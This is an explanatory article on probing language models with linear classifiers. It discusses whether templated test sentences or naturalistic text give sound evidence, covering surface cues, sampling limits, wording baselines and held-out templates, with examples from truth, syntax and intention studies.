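# Templated and naturalistic test text in probing studies of language models

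## Probes, templates and natural text

Probing is a way to study what information a language model carries internally while it processes text. A researcher runs sentences with known labels, such as true or false, through the model, records the numbers it computes, and fits a small classifier to predict the labels from those numbers. If the classifier also succeeds on sentences it was not fitted on, the researcher concludes that the model carries information about the label.

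Many studies make these sentences from templates, which are fixed sentence frames with slots that the researcher fills from lists. Templates can produce any number of cleanly labelled sentences. Reviewers often object that a probe fitted on them may have learned the frame rather than the concept, and they ask for a test on natural text. This request is vague because much text falls between a filled-in template and a sentence taken from existing writing.

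### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is a list of numbers typically thousands of entries long. In the most common design, a token's activation can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the activation at the end of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence.

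A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. A linear probe turns an activation h into a single number:

score = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. The probe assigns one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The boundary between the two labels is flat in the space of activations, and w is the direction at right angles to it, which is why papers on truthfulness refer to a "truth direction".

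Fitting a probe means choosing w and b from labelled examples without changing the language model. The usual method, logistic regression, converts each score into a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then adjusts w and b to bring those values as close as possible to the labels. A simpler method sets w to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that in larger models the simpler method generalises about as well as logistic regression.

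Researchers mostly keep the classifier simple. Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, describes an experiment in which Hewitt and Liang gave probes randomised labels, which a probe can only get right by memorising. The gap between accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear probes. A powerful classifier can therefore score well by learning the task itself, and its score is then weak evidence about the language model.

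The word "probing" also has a behavioural sense, in which a researcher gives the model a sentence with a blank, such as "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". The only evidence is the model's output. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, in *Holmes*, surveyed 274 studies of what language models know about language and found that 74% fitted classifiers to internal representations, while 20% had the model fill gaps. Both groups use the word "probing" and both use templates, which makes the literature confusing to search. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, calls gap-filling work behavioural and reserves "probing" for attempts to decode information from activations. The objection about templates and probes concerns the decoding sense.

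### An example with cities

Marks and Tegmark built one of their datasets from the frame "The city of [city] is in [country]." They took cities of more than 500,000 people from a public list and dropped city-states and any city that shared its name with another on the list. For each remaining city, they wrote one true statement and one false one, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China."

Marks and Tegmark drew the country in each false statement with a probability equal to its share of the true statements, so that the last word alone does not reveal the label. If they had picked countries at random from a list of all countries, "China", which has many large cities, would have ended far more true statements than false ones, and a classifier could have done well by using only that word.

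Each sentence produces an activation for every token at every layer, so a study must choose which to read. For this dataset, Marks and Tegmark read the last token, which is the full stop rather than the country's name. They chose it because, when they read the final word, the most prominent differences among the activations sometimes reflected the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. To choose a layer, they ran a preliminary experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. They copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and recorded which copies pushed the model towards answering "TRUE". Those copies included a group at the end of the statement. Marks and Tegmark settled on layer 15 for this model. Many other studies instead fit a probe at each of a range of layers and compare the results.

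As an invented example, suppose an activation has only two entries and fitting the probe gives w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1. If the activation at the full stop of "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq." is (2.0, 0.5), the score is 3.0 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe classifies the statement as true. If the activation for the version with "China" is (0.4, 0.6), the score is 0.6 − 0.6 − 1 = −1.0, and the probe classifies it as false. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of entries.

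### Testing and scoring

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples almost perfectly even when there is nothing to find, so only its performance on held-out sentences counts. Marks and Tegmark fitted on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%. Where the same fact appears in several wordings, a random split of sentences is too lenient, because the same fact may end up in both the fitting and the test data. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, therefore split their medical questions by fact, keeping the correct and incorrect answers to a question on the same side. The chance level also needs checking. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, refitted probes on shuffled labels with only 120 messages, and the best of these probes reached 0.61 at one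 layer, where random guessing would give 0.50.

The two most common measures of performance are accuracy and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is the share of test sentences that the probe labels correctly, and it depends on a threshold, which is zero in the example above. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it does not depend on a threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

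An example with four sentences shows how accuracy and AUROC differ. Suppose two true statements score 1.5 and 0.2, and two false ones score −1.0 and 0.4. With the threshold at zero, the probe gets three of the four right, an accuracy of 0.75. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is also 0.75. Now add 2 to every score, as might happen if a change of writing style shifted all the activations in the same direction. The order of the sentences has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.75, but every score is now positive, so the probe classifies every sentence as true and accuracy falls to 0.5. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a study of probes for harmful requests, reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and advises anyone who deploys such a probe to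 recalibrate it on their own data.

A frozen probe is applied to a new kind of text with its weights, layer and threshold unchanged, which tests whether the direction found on the old text still separates the labels. Its performance on the new text is called transfer. A refitted probe is trained on the new text, so it tests only whether some direction separates the labels there. If the frozen probe fails but a refitted probe succeeds, the failure can't be explained by the new text carrying no readable signal. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of truth probes, plots frozen and refitted probes side by side to make this comparison.

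A good score might indicate readability or use. A concept is readable in a model when a simple probe recovers it from the activations better than suitable baselines do. The model uses the concept when its computation relies on that information to produce output.

### From the template to found text

A templated set is training or test text that a researcher makes by filling in templates, so the labels are set by how the text is built. A naturalistic set is any text that does not come from the study's templates. Because naturalistic text can have very different origins, it helps to treat the two types as ends of a range.

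The most templated test text uses a single frame, such as the city sentences, where every example has the same words in the same order except in two slots. A bank of several frames adds some variety. Kwon studied whether a model registers if the sender of a message wants recognition for something they have made or criticism of it, and wrote eight phrasings of each wish. Kwon trained the probe on seven phrasings and tested it on the eighth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* did the same with five wordings. Holding out a wording is a harder test than holding out a city, but one person or team wrote all the wordings at the same time and for the same purpose, so they may share patterns that the author never noticed.

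Some test sets keep the structure of natural sentences but replace the content words. Millière describes a study by Gulordava and colleagues, who took sentences from annotated collections in several languages and swapped every content word for a random word of the same grammatical form. The resulting sentences are grammatical but nonsensical, so they are closer to templated text than their origin suggests.

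Test text can also be paraphrased by a language model. Mishra and colleagues took 500 facts from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite each in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. With a correct and an incorrect answer for each fact, this gave 4,000 texts. The wording varies far more than any set of templates would allow. But one model wrote all of it on instruction, and its imitations of patient and colloquial writing, which included "tbh" and "lol", are not a sample of how people write. The team repeated the main experiment with rewrites by a second model, from a different company, to check that the result did not depend on the first model's habits.

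Messages that the researcher writes by hand, without a template, are a little closer to natural text. After fitting a probe on templated messages, Kwon tested it on hand-written ones such as "six months sober today, wanted to tell someone". These read like messages people send, but the researcher who wrote them knew the hypothesis and the intended label, which made it hard to avoid choosing clear cases.

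Curated benchmarks are harder to classify, because the term does not specify where the text came from. Marks and Tegmark tested their probes on three "uncurated" sets from earlier work. One of these, CommonClaim, consists of statements that GPT-3 generated and people then labelled. It is naturalistic in the sense that Marks and Tegmark did not generate it from a template, but no person wrote it. The exam questions in MedQA, by contrast, existed before the study and served another purpose. They also follow a strict house style, with wrong answers designed to tempt the candidate.

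The most natural test text is text that people wrote for their own reasons and that researchers used without editing. In an early study that Millière recounts, Linzen and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement on sentences from Wikipedia. Mishra and colleagues included 84 unedited medical questions that members of the public had posted and verified clinicians had answered.

Only this last kind should be called "real text" without qualification. Exam questions are real exam text, and if a probe meant for exam questions works on them, researchers could fairly say it passed a test on real data. The same result would be much weaker evidence that the probe works on messages from patients. Model-written paraphrases and the researcher's own messages may be useful tests, but calling them real hides who chose the words and whether that person or model was following the study's specification, which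 readers need to know.

Researchers usually alter even naturally occurring text before probing. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, every input, whatever its source, ended with the same request to say whether the answer was medically correct, and the probe read the activation at the last token of that request. The researchers used the clinicians' replies only as a source for the correct claims. The 84 questions were real, but the researchers produced the claims attached to them and the final request.

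### Why researchers use templates

Researchers use templates partly for convenience, but also because templated statements come with known labels, unlike found text. Nobody needs to judge whether Baghdad is in China, because the list that filled the slots already contains the answer. CommonClaim relies on human labellers, and it still contained "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" after Marks and Tegmark removed every statement on which the labellers disagreed. When a probe's output differs from that statement's label, it is unclear which is wrong.

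Templates also make it possible to write matched pairs, which almost never occur in found text. A matched pair is two texts that differ only in the part meant to change the concept. In one of Kwon's pairs, both messages end "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Just before that, one sender says they are proud of it, and the other says they would rather hear the flaws now. Kwon read the activation after the end of the message, so the words nearest to that point are identical in both, and any difference between the two activations must come from the opening clause.

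A third use of templates is to produce many examples of rare cases. A test of subject-verb agreement is most informative when nouns of the wrong number come between the subject and its verb, as "cabinet" does in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", and sentences with several such nouns are uncommon in ordinary writing. Marvin and Linzen later built their test sentences from templates instead of collecting them, according to Millière for wider coverage and finer control over confounds. *BLiMP*, a benchmark of the same type, has 67 kinds of sentence pair, with 1,000 pairs of each. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) makes the general case by comparing probing data to software engineers' diagnostic suites, which collect specific tests for corner cases and need not resemble everyday input.

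The same control lets a researcher separate truth from probability, which tend to go together. In the city dataset, the truth of a statement had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model gave it, so a probe that seemed to detect truth might have been detecting plausibility. Marks and Tegmark therefore made a second set from the frame "The city of [city] is not in [country]." True statements in that set are mostly improbable, and the correlation was −0.63. A probe that detects plausibility should do well on the first set and badly on the second. Marks and Tegmark also made a set by joining two city statements with "and", each true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71. The probability that both are true is then one half, which balances the labels while keeping the two statements independent of each other.

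This control extends only to the cues that the designer thought of. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on the letters and words of the statements in these datasets, without using activations. The classifiers did no better than chance on most of the datasets, so precautions like sampling false countries had worked. But on the two datasets that compare numbers, with frames such as "x is larger than y", they reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99.

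## The objection to templated probes, premise by premise

A reviewer who writes that a probe "may have learned the template" could mean two things. One is that the probe may have scored well by using some feature of the wording that happened to match the labels, in which case the score is no evidence about the concept. The other is that the probe may have learned the concept only as it appears in a handful of sentence frames, and might miss it in other text. These arguments have different premises, and an author can fully answer one without addressing the other. If the reviewer asks only for natural text, the author can't tell which one to answer.

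### The cue argument

A surface cue is a feature of wording, length or format that predicts the label without the concept. The cue argument has three premises:

1. In the templated set, some surface cue predicts the label.
2. Fitting a probe finds whatever separates the two classes, whether that is the concept or the cue.
3. The held-out sentences come from the same templates, so they contain the same cue.

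It follows that a high score on held-out sentences does not show that the concept is readable.

Whether a cue exists is a factual question, and the answer varies by dataset. Garg used word classifiers and found a nearly perfect cue in the two datasets that compare numbers and none in most of the others. If a reviewer names a suspected cue, the author can check for it. Without a named cue, the objection is only that one might exist, which is true of any dataset, including natural text.

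People often state the second premise as if a probe always prefers the cue to the concept. In fact it usually ends up with a mixture, as a simplified case shows. Suppose that the concept and the cue each push the activation h in a fixed direction:

h = c·u + s·v

Here u is the direction for the concept and v is the direction for the cue. The number c is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and s works the same way for the cue. Leaving out the constant b, the probe's score is

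w · h = c(w · u) + s(w · v)

In the templates the cue always matches the label, so s = c and the score becomes c(w · u + w · v). Two probes with the same sum w · u + w · v therefore give identical scores to every templated sentence, and testing on held-out templated data cannot distinguish them. For example, a probe with w · u = 2 and w · v = 0 uses only the concept, while a probe with w · u = 0 and w · v = 2 uses only the cue. On text where the cue and the concept disagree, so that s = −c, the first probe is always right and the second is always wrong.

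The fitting method determines where between these extremes a real probe falls. Under the difference-of-averages method, the two averages are u + v and −u − v, so w = 2(u + v). If u and v are at right angles, then w · u = 2|u|² and w · v = 2|v|², where |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. A cue that moves the activations twice as far as the concept does therefore counts four times as much in the score, and the probe will be wrong whenever the two disagree. If the concept moves the activations further, the probe's output matches the concept when they disagree, and the cue only inflates the probe's scores on the templates. Showing that the templates contain a cue therefore does not show that the probe depends on it. Real activations are also noisy, and most cues match the label only some of the time, so in some examples the concept matches the label and the cue does not, which shifts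 the fit towards the concept.

Whether the third premise holds depends on what the researcher held out. It holds fully for new cities in an old frame, but only partly for a new frame. In a new frame, the only cues left are habits common to all of the author's wordings, such as making the positive examples longer.

The cue argument shows only that a score doesn't support a claim, and the claim may still be true. Showing that the probe relied on the wording takes further evidence.

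### The sampling argument

The sampling argument needs no cue and no mistake by the probe:

1. The frames in a study cover only a few of the ways in which language expresses the concept.
2. A model may carry the concept differently in other text, so a direction that works for these frames may fail there.
3. The study's claim is about the concept in general.

The result may then be sound for the frames and still fail to support the claim. In the notation above, suppose there is no cue, so that h = c·u in the templates, and that in other text the concept moves the activations along a different direction, u′. The probe fits w to u. If u′ is at right angles to u, the frozen probe scores every sentence in the other text zero, although a probe refitted on that text would separate the classes perfectly.

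Truth probes have had this problem with negation. Marks and Tegmark describe the field as controversial partly because others had shown that such probes failed to generalise in basic ways. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler give negated statements as an example of where lie classifiers may fail. A probe fitted on sentences such as "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" can classify affirmative sentences correctly and still misclassify "The city of Baghdad is not in Iraq."

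Research on binding provides a similar case. Binding is how a model links a name to what the text says about it, so that after "Ann loves pie" it can answer who loves pie. Earlier studies used short lists of such statements and found strong evidence that models retrieve the name by its position in the list. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) lengthened the lists and found that position became unreliable for items in the middle, and that models also use other means of retrieval. The earlier finding was correct for short lists but did not describe how models retrieve names in general.

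### Why repairing one leaves the other

The city sentences show that a researcher can deal with cues without answering the sampling argument. Marks and Tegmark sampled countries in a way that keeps the last word from revealing the label. But every sentence still uses the same frame, so choosing the countries carefully can't show how the probe would behave on a newspaper article.

The reverse case is just as easy to construct. Suppose a researcher collects ten thousand true statements from an encyclopedia and ten thousand false ones from a website that records rumours. The sampling argument is much weaker here because the sentences vary widely. But the cue argument is stronger, because a probe could separate the two sources by their style, without any information about truth.

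Natural text therefore helps with the problem of cues when the researcher applies a frozen probe to it, because a cue from the templates is unlikely to predict the label in text from elsewhere. But if the researcher refits the probe on the natural text, the probe can learn whatever new cues that text contains.

### Passing a syntax test without syntax

Both arguments appeared in the language model literature before the recent studies of truth and intention. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, made the cue argument against a specific templated test and supported it by showing that models without access to sentence structure could pass the test.

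Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen designed a test in 2019 to find out whether a language model distinguishes sentences that look alike but differ in structure. One such pair is "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers", where the cake is the object of "baked", and "The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers", where the baker is the subject of "baked". The test is based on priming, an effect from psychology in which people who have read several sentences with one structure find further sentences with that structure more predictable. To test a language model for this effect, one trains it briefly on sentences with one structure and measures how far its surprisal falls on new sentences with the same structure. Surprisal measures how improbable the words are according to the model.

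Prasad and colleagues filled templates to make seven types of sentence, five with relative clauses like those above and two with coordinated clauses. For each type they made five sets, each with 20 sentences for the brief training and 50 for the test. They kept vocabulary overlap low, varied the word order with optional modifiers, and required every sentence to make sense. They then tested 75 LSTMs, neural networks that read text one word at a time. Surprisal fell more when the training and test sentences were of the same type, and Prasad and colleagues took this as evidence that the models represent syntax.

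Kodner and Gupta suspected two cues and built a baseline for each. Some word sequences might appear in only one type of sentence, as "that the" does in the cake example. Because the sentences had to make sense, each type might also contain many verbs and nouns that tend to occur together in ordinary text.

The baseline for word sequences was an n-gram model, which predicts each word from at most the three words before it and so cannot represent the structure of a sentence. Same-type training still lowered surprisal more than different-type training for six of the seven types, though the difference was not statistically significant for one of the coordination types. The effect was reversed for one type of passive relative clause. The n-gram models' average effect was also slightly larger when the training and test sentences matched in finer details. It was 0.610 when they matched both in whether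 they were passive and in whether the relative clause was shortened, and 0.572 when they matched in neither.

To test the role of vocabulary, Kodner and Gupta returned to the LSTMs and scrambled the words of each training sentence, but left the test sentences intact. These models might have learned some syntax earlier, but the scrambled sentences had no relative clauses for them to recognise. Same-type training again had a larger effect for six of the seven types. The average effect was 0.65 when the sentences matched in both of the finer respects and 0.43 when they matched in neither, a bigger gap than for the n-gram models.

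The n-gram models also told coordination sentences from relative clauses only when the training sentences were coordinated, while the scrambled training worked only when they were relative clauses. Kodner and Gupta concluded that word order and vocabulary together probably explain the original result, which goes a little beyond their evidence. Both baselines had smaller effects than the original LSTMs, and Kodner and Gupta did not build a baseline that combined the two cues, so the remaining difference could still reflect syntax. They did show that the test could not determine whether syntax was responsible. It checked only whether surprisal fell more for sentences of the same type as the training sentences, not by how much, and a model that did not represent structure could pass.

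They blamed templates in general for part of this problem. Reducing the variety of ordinary text to a few kinds of sentence creates unintended regularities. Their main remedy was to run non-syntactic baselines on every such test. They also proposed testing syntax through practical tasks on natural text, such as question answering, but acknowledged that those tasks also contain unintended cues.

### Different rankings on templates and natural text

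Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, provide evidence for the sampling argument. They tested 16 language models, some trained on general English and others on biomedical text. They gave the models sentences with a blank and scored how often the correct name or term ranked first among all the candidates in the dataset. Four of the ten datasets used templates.

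Two collections of facts, Google-RE and T-REx, have both templated and natural text, so they allow a direct comparison. One item's template is "Peter F. Martin (born ___)", and its natural version is a Wikipedia sentence that also describes him as an American politician. The top-ranked models were much the same on both forms, but the lower rankings changed. On Google-RE, Bioformer, a biomedical model, ranked seventh on the natural sentences and fifteenth on the templates, while RoBERTa-base went from twelfth to seventh. On T-REx, the larger version of RoBERTa went from seventh to twelfth.

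Templates do not explain all of these changes, since rankings also differed between datasets of the same kind, as Shaier and colleagues point out. Some ranks also reflect tiny differences in accuracy. Bioformer's accuracy on the Google-RE templates was about 0.001, level with two other models. But a researcher who compared the weaker models using only templates would have reached different conclusions from one who used only natural text.

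Models scored lower with templates than with natural sentences. Average accuracy was 0.025 with templates and 0.094 with natural sentences on Google-RE, and 0.11 and 0.21 on T-REx. A reviewer who distrusts templates would expect the opposite, that templates make models look better than they are. Shaier and colleagues suggest that models handle fragments such as "(born ___)" badly because such text is rare in their training data. They also found that models tended to repeat the same answers to a template whatever name filled the slot, which suggests that the template, rather than the name, determined the answer.

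But the higher scores on natural sentences may partly reflect helpful context or memorised text. The words around the blank can narrow down the answer, and several of the models had trained on Wikipedia, where the sentences came from. Shaier and colleagues avoided memorised text in their new biomedical dataset by using only abstracts from after the newest biomedical model's release, but that dataset has no templated version.

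### From behaviour to activations

Both studies test behaviour. Kodner and Gupta measured the probabilities that models assigned to words, and Shaier and colleagues measured how models filled in blanks. Neither study fitted a classifier to activations, so neither shows that a probe, in the sense used here, has relied on a cue or failed on new text.

Kodner and Gupta's case is the closer parallel to probing. Training a model briefly on templated sentences and then testing it on more of them resembles fitting a probe and scoring it on held-out data, and a shortcut can succeed in the same way. Shaier and colleagues did not fit anything to the templates, so their results bear only on whether a few templates can represent the rest of language.

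Direct evidence also shows that behavioural scores and probe scores can differ. *BLiMP* tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared *BLiMP* scores with the results of syntax probes across 32 models and found that the probe results did not explain the scores. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in language models and found a similar mismatch. Models did clearly better on some grammatical phenomena than on others in behavioural tests, but probes succeeded about equally often on all of them. Of the 147 studies that used probing, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues warn that journals and conferences may favour positive results, and that a probe's success does not reliably measure what the model does with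 the information.

In the same review's database, the number of probing studies on bidirectional models, the family that includes BERT, fell from 27 in 2022, when Belinkov's critical review of probing appeared in a journal, to 11 in 2023. Graichen and colleagues think awareness of the method's limits may explain the decline. Another possible reason is that researchers were turning from BERT to GPT-type models, which are not included in this count.

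Researchers have since raised a version of this worry about newer methods that use a second language model to describe activations in words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, ask whether such descriptions reveal anything about the first model's internal workings or only repeat information about the text it received.

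### What reviewers have written

In published reviews from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, a reviewer makes the sampling argument about a paper that did not use probes, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020). Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied which parts of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, contribute to gender bias. They intervened on the model's components while it processed templated sentences about people in various professions, and concluded that the effects came mainly from a small share of those components.

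In the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews, the third reviewer called the setup "overly simplified" and doubted that this conclusion would hold for more complex sentences. The reviewer noted that the study gave the model only the opening clause and varied only the nouns, although verbs can carry gender associations too, and asked what would happen with "The nurse cried when he started cooking dinner at home." None of the four reviewers suggested that a cue in the templates had produced the result.

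The objection did not prevent acceptance, and NeurIPS gave Vig and colleagues a spotlight presentation. The first reviewer raised their score after reading the authors' response, but their concerns had been about the assumptions behind the causal analysis. The meta-review, which summarizes the case for a decision, called the experiments thorough and did not mention the templates. A single paper cannot show how often reviewers raise the objection or how often it decides the outcome.

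Conference procedures give reviewers and authors a reason to be specific. Reviewers for ACL (2023), a leading computational linguistics conference, are asked to list a paper's weaknesses and the main risks of presenting it, and to follow the conference's policies on what should not count as a weakness. At ICML, a machine-learning conference, authors get a rebuttal and one follow-up, each of at most 5,000 characters. If a reviewer is worried about sampling and the author uses the rebuttal to prove that the templates contain no cue, the author has only the follow-up left to address sampling.

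### The case for controlled text

Researchers who use templates have three replies to these arguments, and each protects a different kind of claim.

One reply is that many probing studies claim only that a model trained to predict text sometimes carries a certain kind of information in a readable form. One sound example is enough to establish that, so the test text doesn't need to be a representative sample. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) uses inputs as simple as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and aims to read from the model's activations who has which job. If the probe really recovers this, the model carries the information in readable form for at least that text. A failure on novels would limit the finding but not overturn it.

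This fully answers the sampling argument, as long as the author keeps to the modest claim. It does not answer the cue argument, because a cue would mean that the example was not sound. In the Greg and Laura case, a probe that finds the words "nurse" and "physicist" has not shown that the model links them to the right people. One way to check would be to swap the two jobs, which changes the correct answer but keeps the words the same.

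Another reply is that natural text rarely contains the cases that would settle the question, which Kodner and Gupta concede even as they criticise templates. In an invented example, a probe meant to read whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural instead reads the number of the noun nearest the verb. If the two differ in only 20 of 1,000 newspaper sentences, the probe still gets 980 right. On a templated set where the two always differ, it gets none right. The templated set shows that the probe relies on a cue present in the natural text.

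This reply defends claims that a probe detects one property rather than another that usually accompanies it, such as the subject's number rather than the nearest noun's, or truth rather than plausibility. It also explains why researchers still write templated tests. For example, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) uses both *BLiMP* and a newer benchmark, *PoSH-Bench*, which has 4,500 templated sentence pairs in nine categories. The reply does not show that a probe works on ordinary text, where the difficult cases may be rare but the wording is far more varied.

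The remaining reply is that researchers can tell what caused a difference only if they control the text. In a matched pair, only the part that differs could be the cause. The NeurIPS reviewer's sentence about the nurse lacks this control. The reviewer observes that "nurse", "cried" and "cooking dinner at home" may all have associations with women, and the sentence then uses "he". If the model behaved oddly on that sentence, nobody could say which word was responsible. The richer text that the same reviewer requests would make the result more general but the cause harder to identify.

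This reply protects claims about causes and is the strongest answer to the cue argument, but the part that differs still consists of words. If one message always contains "I'm proud of it" and the other always contains "tell me the flaws", a probe can tell them apart by the word "proud" without detecting what the sender wants. The researcher must also vary the wording, or arrange the set so that each word appears equally often under both labels, as Marks and Tegmark did with their countries. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026), a behavioural study of verb meaning, adds another check. Its pairs differ only in one verb, and it tests models trained on one dataset with pairs made from another to make sure that success does not come from quirks of a dataset.

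Control also limits what a researcher can study. Graichen and colleagues note that *BLiMP* covers only phenomena that fit easily into pairs of sentences, so even a large templated benchmark leaves out much of English grammar.

None of the three replies supports a claim that a probe will work on the text a model receives in use. Feng and colleagues present their probes as a possible way to monitor models for unfaithful responses, and a monitor has to work on whatever people type. For that purpose, a researcher has to test the probe on such text, even after showing that the information exists somewhere in the model, that the probe handles rare cases, or what causes a difference between two sentences.

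## When the probe reads the wording

Researchers can test the cue argument with experiments, because a probe that relies on wording behaves differently from one that reads the concept when the wording and the concept point to different labels. Four common checks are easy to confuse because each compares the probe's score with a second score that should be near chance. But they rule out different explanations, and two of them, shuffled labels and control tasks, do not address the cue argument.

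### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest check is to shuffle the labels. The researcher keeps the activations, reassigns the labels at random and repeats the whole procedure, including the test on held-out examples. The labels now have nothing to do with the text, so any score above chance comes from luck or from a fault in the procedure. Kwon did this ten times at each layer and required the real probe to beat the best shuffled score.

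Comparing the probe's scores on real and shuffled labels rules out the explanation that it found an accidental pattern in a small sample. The comparison doesn't rule out that the probe relies on a cue in the wording, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to the cue as well as to the concept. A probe that relied entirely on a cue would still score 1.00 on the real labels and about 0.5 on the shuffled ones.

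Hewitt and Liang's tests with randomised labels, which they call control tasks, catch a different problem, memorisation. They worked with labels that belong to single words, such as parts of speech. In a control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs, so "house" might always belong to class 3. The same words turn up again in the test sentences, so memorising the labels pays off there, which it would not do if the researcher had shuffled the labels afresh for every occurrence. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

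selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 0.97 on parts of speech and 0.92 on the control task, while another scores 0.95 and 0.65. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 0.05 for the first probe and 0.30 for the second. The second probe gives better evidence about the language model despite its lower accuracy, because the first is flexible enough that it could have got most of its score by memorising words.

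For the city sentences, the equivalent would be to give each city a random label and keep that label for every sentence about the city. This control is informative only if the same cities appear in the fitting and test data. If the researcher holds out cities, memorised labels don't help, and any probe should score at chance on the control task. Selectivity can also be high when the probe relies on a cue in the wording. If a word in the template predicts the label, a linear probe can use it to do well on the real task, but the word doesn't help on the control task.

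### Wording baselines

A researcher can check for the cue directly with a wording baseline, a classifier that is given only the text. The researcher trains it on the same examples as the probe and tests both on the same held-out examples. Garg trained several linear and non-linear classifiers on counts of short letter sequences, single words and word pairs, and chose the best using part of the training data. If such a classifier scores at chance, the text contains no cue that it can use to predict the label. If it matches the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the model represents anything beyond the wording.

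Most cases fall in between, so Garg proposes to report how much of the remaining room the probe fills:

share of headroom = (probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling is the best score anyone could reach from the full text. It is impossible to estimate for published language model probes, and Garg sets it to 1.

Garg re-examined a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who fitted probes to predict the coordinates of named places from Llama-2's activations. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model reached an R² of 0.91, meaning that it accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates. Predicting from the spelling of the names alone gave 0.61. The probe therefore closed 77% of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect score, (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), so the study's claim still holds, but by a smaller margin than the raw score suggests. For places within New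 York City, spelling gave 0.33, and the published probes reached 0.22 on the smallest model and 0.36 on the largest. Many of these names contain a borough or a number, so the scores can't show that the model has a map of the city.

The same comparison applies when the cue isn't a word, as with a model trained on the board game Othello, where placing a disc can flip the colour of others. Li and colleagues had fitted probes for the colour of each square. Garg built a baseline that records which player placed each disc but doesn't account for flips. It reached an accuracy of 0.80, while a linear probe for black, white or empty reached 0.74. When Garg changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" or "empty", relative to the player about to move, the linear probe reached 0.99 and the baseline 0.81. Whether the linear probe beat the baseline therefore depended on the researcher's choice of labels.

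A reviewer can compute a baseline of this kind for any paper that releases its texts, labels and split. But a low baseline is weaker evidence than a high one, because the text contains everything the model received, and a better classifier might find a cue that counts of letters and words miss.

### Holding out whole templates

The remaining check is to hold out whole templates instead of items, so that a cue that belongs to particular frames stops helping.

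Kwon combined several precautions in the messages whose senders want either recognition or criticism. There are 120 messages, two for each of 60 objects, and each object appears once under each label, so a probe can't infer the label from the object's name. The two messages about an object differ only in the opening clause, and Kwon held out one of the eight phrasings of each intention at a time.

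A word-count classifier scored 0.48 on phrasings left out of its training data. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, the probe scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24; the best shuffled scores at those layers were 0.56, 0.61 and 0.56. Kwon repeated the test on five more models from four families in all. The probe scored 1.00 at each model's best layer, and the word-count classifier never scored above 0.48.

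Kwon also built a deliberately leaky version, in which the opening clauses used distinct vocabulary and every phrasing also appeared in the fitting data. The probe scored 1.00 at every layer, including layer 6. Kwon concludes that a signal from the wording is readable from the early layers on, whereas a signal that rises with depth is computed by the model. The contrast between the two versions supports this, but they differ in both the clauses and the split, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed. The leaky version does illustrate why identical endings are not enough by themselves, since the activation at the end can still carry information about the opening words.

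The number of phrasings also limits what the accuracies can show. The 120 messages use only eight phrasings of each intention, so for the question of wording, the sample size is closer to eight than to 120. Each held-out test has about 15 messages, each opening with one of two clauses. An accuracy of 0.74 at layer 6 could mean that the probe got about three in four messages right in every phrasing, or that it got six phrasings right and two wrong.

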